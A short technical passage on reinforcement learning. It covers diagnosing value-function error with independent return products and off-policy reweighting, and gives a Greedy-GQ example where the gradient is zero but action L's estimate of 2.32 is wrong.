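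$$(G_1 - V_\theta(s))(G_2 - V_\theta(s))$$

over many states estimates the mean squared value error without adding the noise of the returns.

If the user cannot run the target policy, the test has to reweight whole trajectories from the behaviour policy, and it soon becomes too noisy to be useful. If the user can run it, returns can reveal errors that the other checks miss. In the Greedy-GQ example, the gradient and $J$ are both zero at $\theta = 0.581$, where the estimate for action L is 2.32, but a single episode shows that L earns no reward.
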